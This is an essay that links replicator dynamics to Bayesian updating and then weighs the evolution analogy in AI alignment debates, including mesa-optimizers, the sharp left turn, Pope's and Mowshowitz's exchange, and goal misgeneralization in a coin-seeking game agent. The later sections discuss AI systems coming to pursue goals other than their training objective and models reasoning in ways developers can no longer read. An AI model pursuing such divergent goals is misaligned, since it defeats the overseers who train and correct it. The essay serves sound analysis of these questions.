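Suppose a population has 100 members of each of two types, with fitness 1 and 3. The next generation has 100 of the first type and 300 of the second, so the shares go from 0.5 each to 0.25 and 0.75. A Bayesian who starts with two equally likely hypotheses and then sees evidence three times as probable under the second will assign them the same values, 0.25 and 0.75.

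A fitness of 3 can't be a probability, but the shares depend only on the ratio of the fitness values, so we can use likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.3. If those were the actual fitness values, the shares would still be 0.25 and 0.75, but the population would shrink to a fifth of its size in one generation. The Bayesian version keeps the shares but leaves out the population size.

Shalizi showed that Bayesian updating is a case of the replicator equation, and Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, stresses that the reverse doesn't follow. The equation describes the shares of any set of quantities that each grow in proportion to their current size. If two savings accounts hold $100 each, and one triples while the other earns nothing, their shares of the total become 0.75 and 0.25, but we wouldn't call this learning.

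The restatement is still useful because it lets biologists apply KL divergence, a tool from Bayesian statistics, even to populations that don't fit the Bayesian description. Harper calls a mix of types evolutionarily stable if it can resist small invasions by other types. For a mix that contains every type, with all fitness values positive, Harper proves that the mix is stable exactly when the KL divergence from it to a nearby population shrinks with each generation.

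### What the identity leaves out

In some populations, a type's fitness depends on how common it is. Suppose predators learn to hunt the more common of two types, so that each type's fitness is proportional to the other's share. Any mixture of the two, even one that is 90% one type, then becomes evenly split in a single generation. To match this, a Bayesian would need evidence that always exactly cancelled the prior. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, preserves the correspondence with Bayesian updating by letting the likelihood depend on the whole population, but acknowledges that ordinary Bayesian likelihoods don't do this.

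The basic equation also leaves out mutation. If a tenth of each type's offspring mutate into the other type, our shares of 0.25 and 0.75 become 0.30 and 0.70. Mutation can introduce a type that the population lacked, whereas Bayes' rule can't raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. Iacovacci concludes that the analogy fails here, but Akyıldız found a match with the hidden Markov models that Xie and colleagues used to describe documents. In that version, the mutation rate corresponds to the chance that the true hypothesis changes between observations. The equations match, but an error in copying DNA doesn't mean that anything in the environment has changed.

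In small populations, the mix of types also changes by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. If the next generation has only four members, each with a 75% chance of being the second type, there is a 32% chance that the first type disappears. By contrast, a Bayesian with the same prior and the same evidence always gets the same posterior.

Changing environments can fit the formula, since Shalizi compares updating to selection "without variation, in a fluctuating environment". But the Bayesian reading can then be misleading. Suppose the second type leaves three times as many descendants as the first in a dry year, and the reverse holds in a wet year. After one year of each, the shares are back at 0.5. The Bayesian reading is that the second year's evidence cancelled the first year's, but biologically nothing was in doubt, because each type did well in the weather that suited it.

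Iacovacci prefers to describe evolution as causal inference, with each mutation as a natural experiment and the parent as the control. This approach splits the change in average fitness into a part due to selection and a part due to mutation. In our example with mutation, average fitness rises by 0.4, from 2 to 2.4, with selection contributing 0.5 and mutation −0.1. A biologist could estimate mutation's effects by comparing parents with their offspring. But a population of bacteria doesn't make this comparison, so "evolution is causal inference" adds the claim that it does.

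### Fitness as evidence

Fitness really is a likelihood when the two types differ only in their chances of surviving to breed. Suppose those chances are 0.2 and 0.6. By Bayes' rule, a survivor picked at random has a 0.75 probability of belonging to the second type. The hypothesis is "this animal belongs to the second type" and the evidence is "this animal survived".

The evidence is about which type the animal belongs to, not about anything the type's behavior might seem to assume. Suppose animals of the second type flee from every rustle in the grass, while the first type waits for a clearer sign of a predator. With fitness 3 against 1, the odds in favor of the second type are 243 to 1 after five generations, even if almost every rustle is the wind. Fleeing unnecessarily does much less harm than being eaten.

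*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) uses the identity without this confusion. It treats the distribution of strategies as an agent's prior, and a strategy's fitness minus the average fitness as the rate at which log-evidence accumulates. It separates this interpretation of the equation from models in which the players themselves reason as Bayesians. We needed the same distinction between behavior and mechanism for language models.

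### The evolution argument

The alignment argument starts from the observation that evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive fitness, yet people use contraception and care about many things besides having descendants. If selection for fitness produced people with other goals, then training an AI on an objective may produce a system that pursues a different one.

In "Risks from Learned Optimization", Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers. They say that most organisms, such as plants, only follow heuristics, while humans also pursue goals. Pursuing goals lets people do things entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers, and also decide not to have children. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and warn that it won't survive intense scrutiny.

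*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies more heavily on the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes evolution as the cautionary tale in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that when food was scarce, a taste for sugar and fat led people to eat well. After people invented Oreos and Doritos, the small difference between what they liked and what was good for them became large. Soares expects something similar with AI systems, which are helpful today but may not remain so once they are more capable.

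This claim goes beyond an existence proof because it predicts how a small mismatch will develop. Whether human history supports that prediction depends on how terms are translated between the frameworks.

### Two ways to match evolution with training

In Harper's mathematics, the continuous replicator equation is a form of gradient ascent called the natural gradient. But the equation describes changes in each type's share of a population, while network training changes the weights of a single model. The equation doesn't specify whether a weight corresponds to a gene, a connection in a brain or neither.

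There are two main candidates:

| In evolution | First mapping | Second mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient training | Designers' choice of network, learning rule and reward |
| Genome | The model's weights | The code and settings for a training run |
| Reproductive fitness | The training objective | What the designers want |
| Learning during a lifetime | Adapting to context after training | Gradient training |
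| An adult person | The trained model in use | The trained model |

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) describes the first mapping in order to criticize it. In an AI that plays Pac-Man, an outer algorithm, probably gradient descent, gradually edits an inner algorithm that chooses the moves. Under the first mapping, evolution edited the brain's algorithm in the same way.

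The second mapping starts from the fact that people learn most of what they know during their lives rather than inheriting it in their genes. A genome builds a brain that can learn, along with circuits that make some experiences rewarding, so it resembles the setup for a training run more than a finished set of weights. The fit isn't perfect because the genome may also encode some specific concepts directly, such as "snake", as a comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* points out.

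### Did culture cause the jump?

That post is the best-known defense of the second mapping. In it, Pope (2023) responds to Soares's idea of a "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Supporters of the idea cite human history, in which our brains changed slowly but our abilities then grew enormously in a short time.

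Pope attributes that growth to culture. On Pope's account, other animals pass on only their genes, while people also pass on some of what they learn. A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates for every generation of natural selection. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

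The arithmetic assumes that one brain update is worth at least one generation of selection, which nobody has measured. Some other animals also teach their young, so culture alone may not explain why the jump happened only in humans. Still, the argument requires only that learning is far faster than selection and that human culture preserved much more of what was learned than other animals' teaching did.

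AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the resulting weights, so they don't waste learning in this way. Some researchers have tried training in two levels, and Pope cites a method that spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner level and got about the same performance. Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn in AI and shouldn't even be used to illustrate one.

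Pope compares evolution to an imaginary car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the "insane space clowns" who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Pope argues that other carmakers have nothing to learn from these explosions. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, replies that if such a company had come to dominate the car market, we would learn something about how far to trust companies. Mowshowitz also argues that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, we would surely find that reassuring about AI, so what actually happened must count as evidence too.

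The point about evidence is correct, but the evidence could be very weak. Suppose we give a 50% chance to the hypothesis that some general feature of optimization makes such jumps certain. If culture had a 99% chance of causing the human jump anyway, seeing the jump raises that 50% only to 50.3%, although a gradual history would have lowered it to zero. If the jump had only a 10% chance without the general feature, seeing it raises the 50% to 91%. In the comments, Pope argues that the jump was almost certain even without a general feature, and calls Mowshowitz's alternative history close to impossible. The "no evidence" conclusion depends on this strong claim about something that happened once.

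Pope agrees that AI could still advance very quickly, for instance if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. Mowshowitz thinks these processes closely resemble culture. Pope sees little resemblance in AI research and a moderate one in data gathering, but argues that similarity is the wrong test anyway, because two processes can share a cause that plays a different role in each. For example, running a more powerful optimizer for longer produces more progress in both AI and human history. In AI, this implies that current trends will continue, while in human history it implies a jump, because culture suddenly put a vast amount of learning to use.

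### What counts as the inner loss?

Pope says that to repeat the human jump for the same reasons, a developer would have to deliberately create an inner optimizer whose loss function doesn't mention human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Mowshowitz asks why it matters whether the developer does this deliberately or whether the loss function "mentions" human values, and why the factor has to be in the billions.

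Part of the disagreement comes from the word "inner". Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for the trained model. Pope's "inner optimizer" is the brain's learning process, whose loss function combines prediction errors with signals from the brain's reward circuits. The closest AI counterpart to that process is training, not the trained model. Pope's first condition therefore describes developers who train on a reward that leaves out what they want, just as the brain's reward circuits leave out genetic fitness.

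So the choice of mapping determines which alignment problem human history illustrates, as the example of ice cream shows. On the first mapping, evolution trained people to like foods that were good for them, and this taste failed to generalize to modern shops, which is an inner alignment failure. On the second, a child's brain receives a reward for eating ice cream and learns to want more. Training worked normally and the fault lies in the reward, which is closer to an outer alignment failure. A commenter on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* raised essentially this question, asking whether the ice cream case was a misgeneralization or "things working as expected".

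The mappings also describe our move to the modern world differently. In the first, evolution trained humans in one environment and tested them in another. Pope objects that nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. In Pope's view, modern people are new learners trained on different data, so comparing them with their ancestors is like comparing two training runs. Mowshowitz finds this no more comforting, because it means a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its training, which developers keep changing.

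In a later comment on Pope's post, a reader asked whether a newer training method, in which models learn to reason at great length before answering, meets Pope's conditions. Another replied that developers can train on the contents of a model's reasoning, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its genome. They added that a model keeps what it has learned from one problem to the next. But they expected developers to lose the ability to train on the contents of the reasoning as models stop reasoning in human language.

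### Shared, different and untested features

Hesse's three groups of properties help sort out what the analogy can support. In the positive analogy, both processes change a system according to how well it does, without specifying how it must succeed. Neither process has goals. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an essay on the alignment forum LessWrong, objects to talk of evolution's "goal", but a reader replied that gradient descent has no goals either. The argument needs only a standard of success, which both processes have.

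Natural selection differs from model training in many ways. Natural selection works through survival and reproduction, while gradient descent computes a useful direction of change for every weight. Developers can also inspect a model, change its reward and start again. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution had to act through a genome, which can't plausibly specify an abstract goal such as "maximize genetic fitness" in every adult, whatever their upbringing. Evolution's failure to produce people with that goal is therefore weak evidence about gradient descent, which directly adjusts the model's equivalent of a brain. It would be better evidence against trying to align an AI by choosing only its architecture and training settings.

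*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals for a trait than like natural selection. This analogy removes one of the differences above by replacing reproductive success with a breeder's judgment. That fits training better, because a breeder can notice a bad result and change course. But bred animals still learn after they are born, so the analogy leaves open what corresponds to a lifetime's learning.

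The most important properties are in the neutral analogy, since nobody yet knows whether they carry over:

- how often a capable AI would come to pursue goals that differ from its training objective
- whether a small mismatch would grow as the AI gained new options, as Soares argues from junk food
- whether developers would notice a mismatch and correct it before it did serious harm.

People also disagree about how well evolution did, which is one reason we can't use its record to settle these questions. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that humans are a success by evolution's own standard, because intelligence enormously increased our reproductive success as a species. If misalignment were a common result of intelligence, Cannell would expect traces of other intelligent species that had gone extinct. But we know of only one species that has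 built a technological civilization, so we can't infer much about how often such species fail. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* observes that people have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could. Whether that counts as "aligned" is a matter of interpretation.

### What holds under either mapping

Both mappings still support the weak conclusion that a system can do well by the standard that shaped it without having that standard as its goal. On the first mapping, selection for reproduction produced people who value other things. On the second, it produced reward circuits that reward other things, and people learned to pursue those. Hubinger and colleagues had this existence proof in mind, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts it in this form.

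Good results in one environment still don't guarantee good results in another, but the practical lesson depends on the mapping. Under the first mapping, developers should worry about giving a finished model unfamiliar inputs. Under the second, they should check whether an old reward still encourages what they want when they train a new model on different data. Developers have reason to do both, regardless of how humans evolved.

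The stronger conclusion that training will produce the wrong goals doesn't follow from either mapping. Human history doesn't establish a rate of failure or give us a reason to think that gradient descent fails as often as natural selection. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, one character asks why anyone would declare the whole problem intractable "on the basis of an analogy to biological evolution" instead of studying how networks learn. Supporters can answer that the argument doesn't need evolution. One commenter on the 2026 essay argues that we can't infer from a low training loss how a system achieves that loss, so we can't be confident about how it will behave in new situations. This is a good reason to test systems, but it doesn't let us predict the results.

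The same essay argues that direct evidence has made the analogy obsolete. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, but nobody should estimate the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war from that fact when there are reports from the war itself. Similarly, researchers can now train networks and see what the networks learn to pursue. The video-game agent that went right instead of going to the coin demonstrates the weak conclusion in a trained network, though a very simple one. Researchers found by experiment how to correct the agent's behavior, which nobody could have worked out from the history of human evolution.
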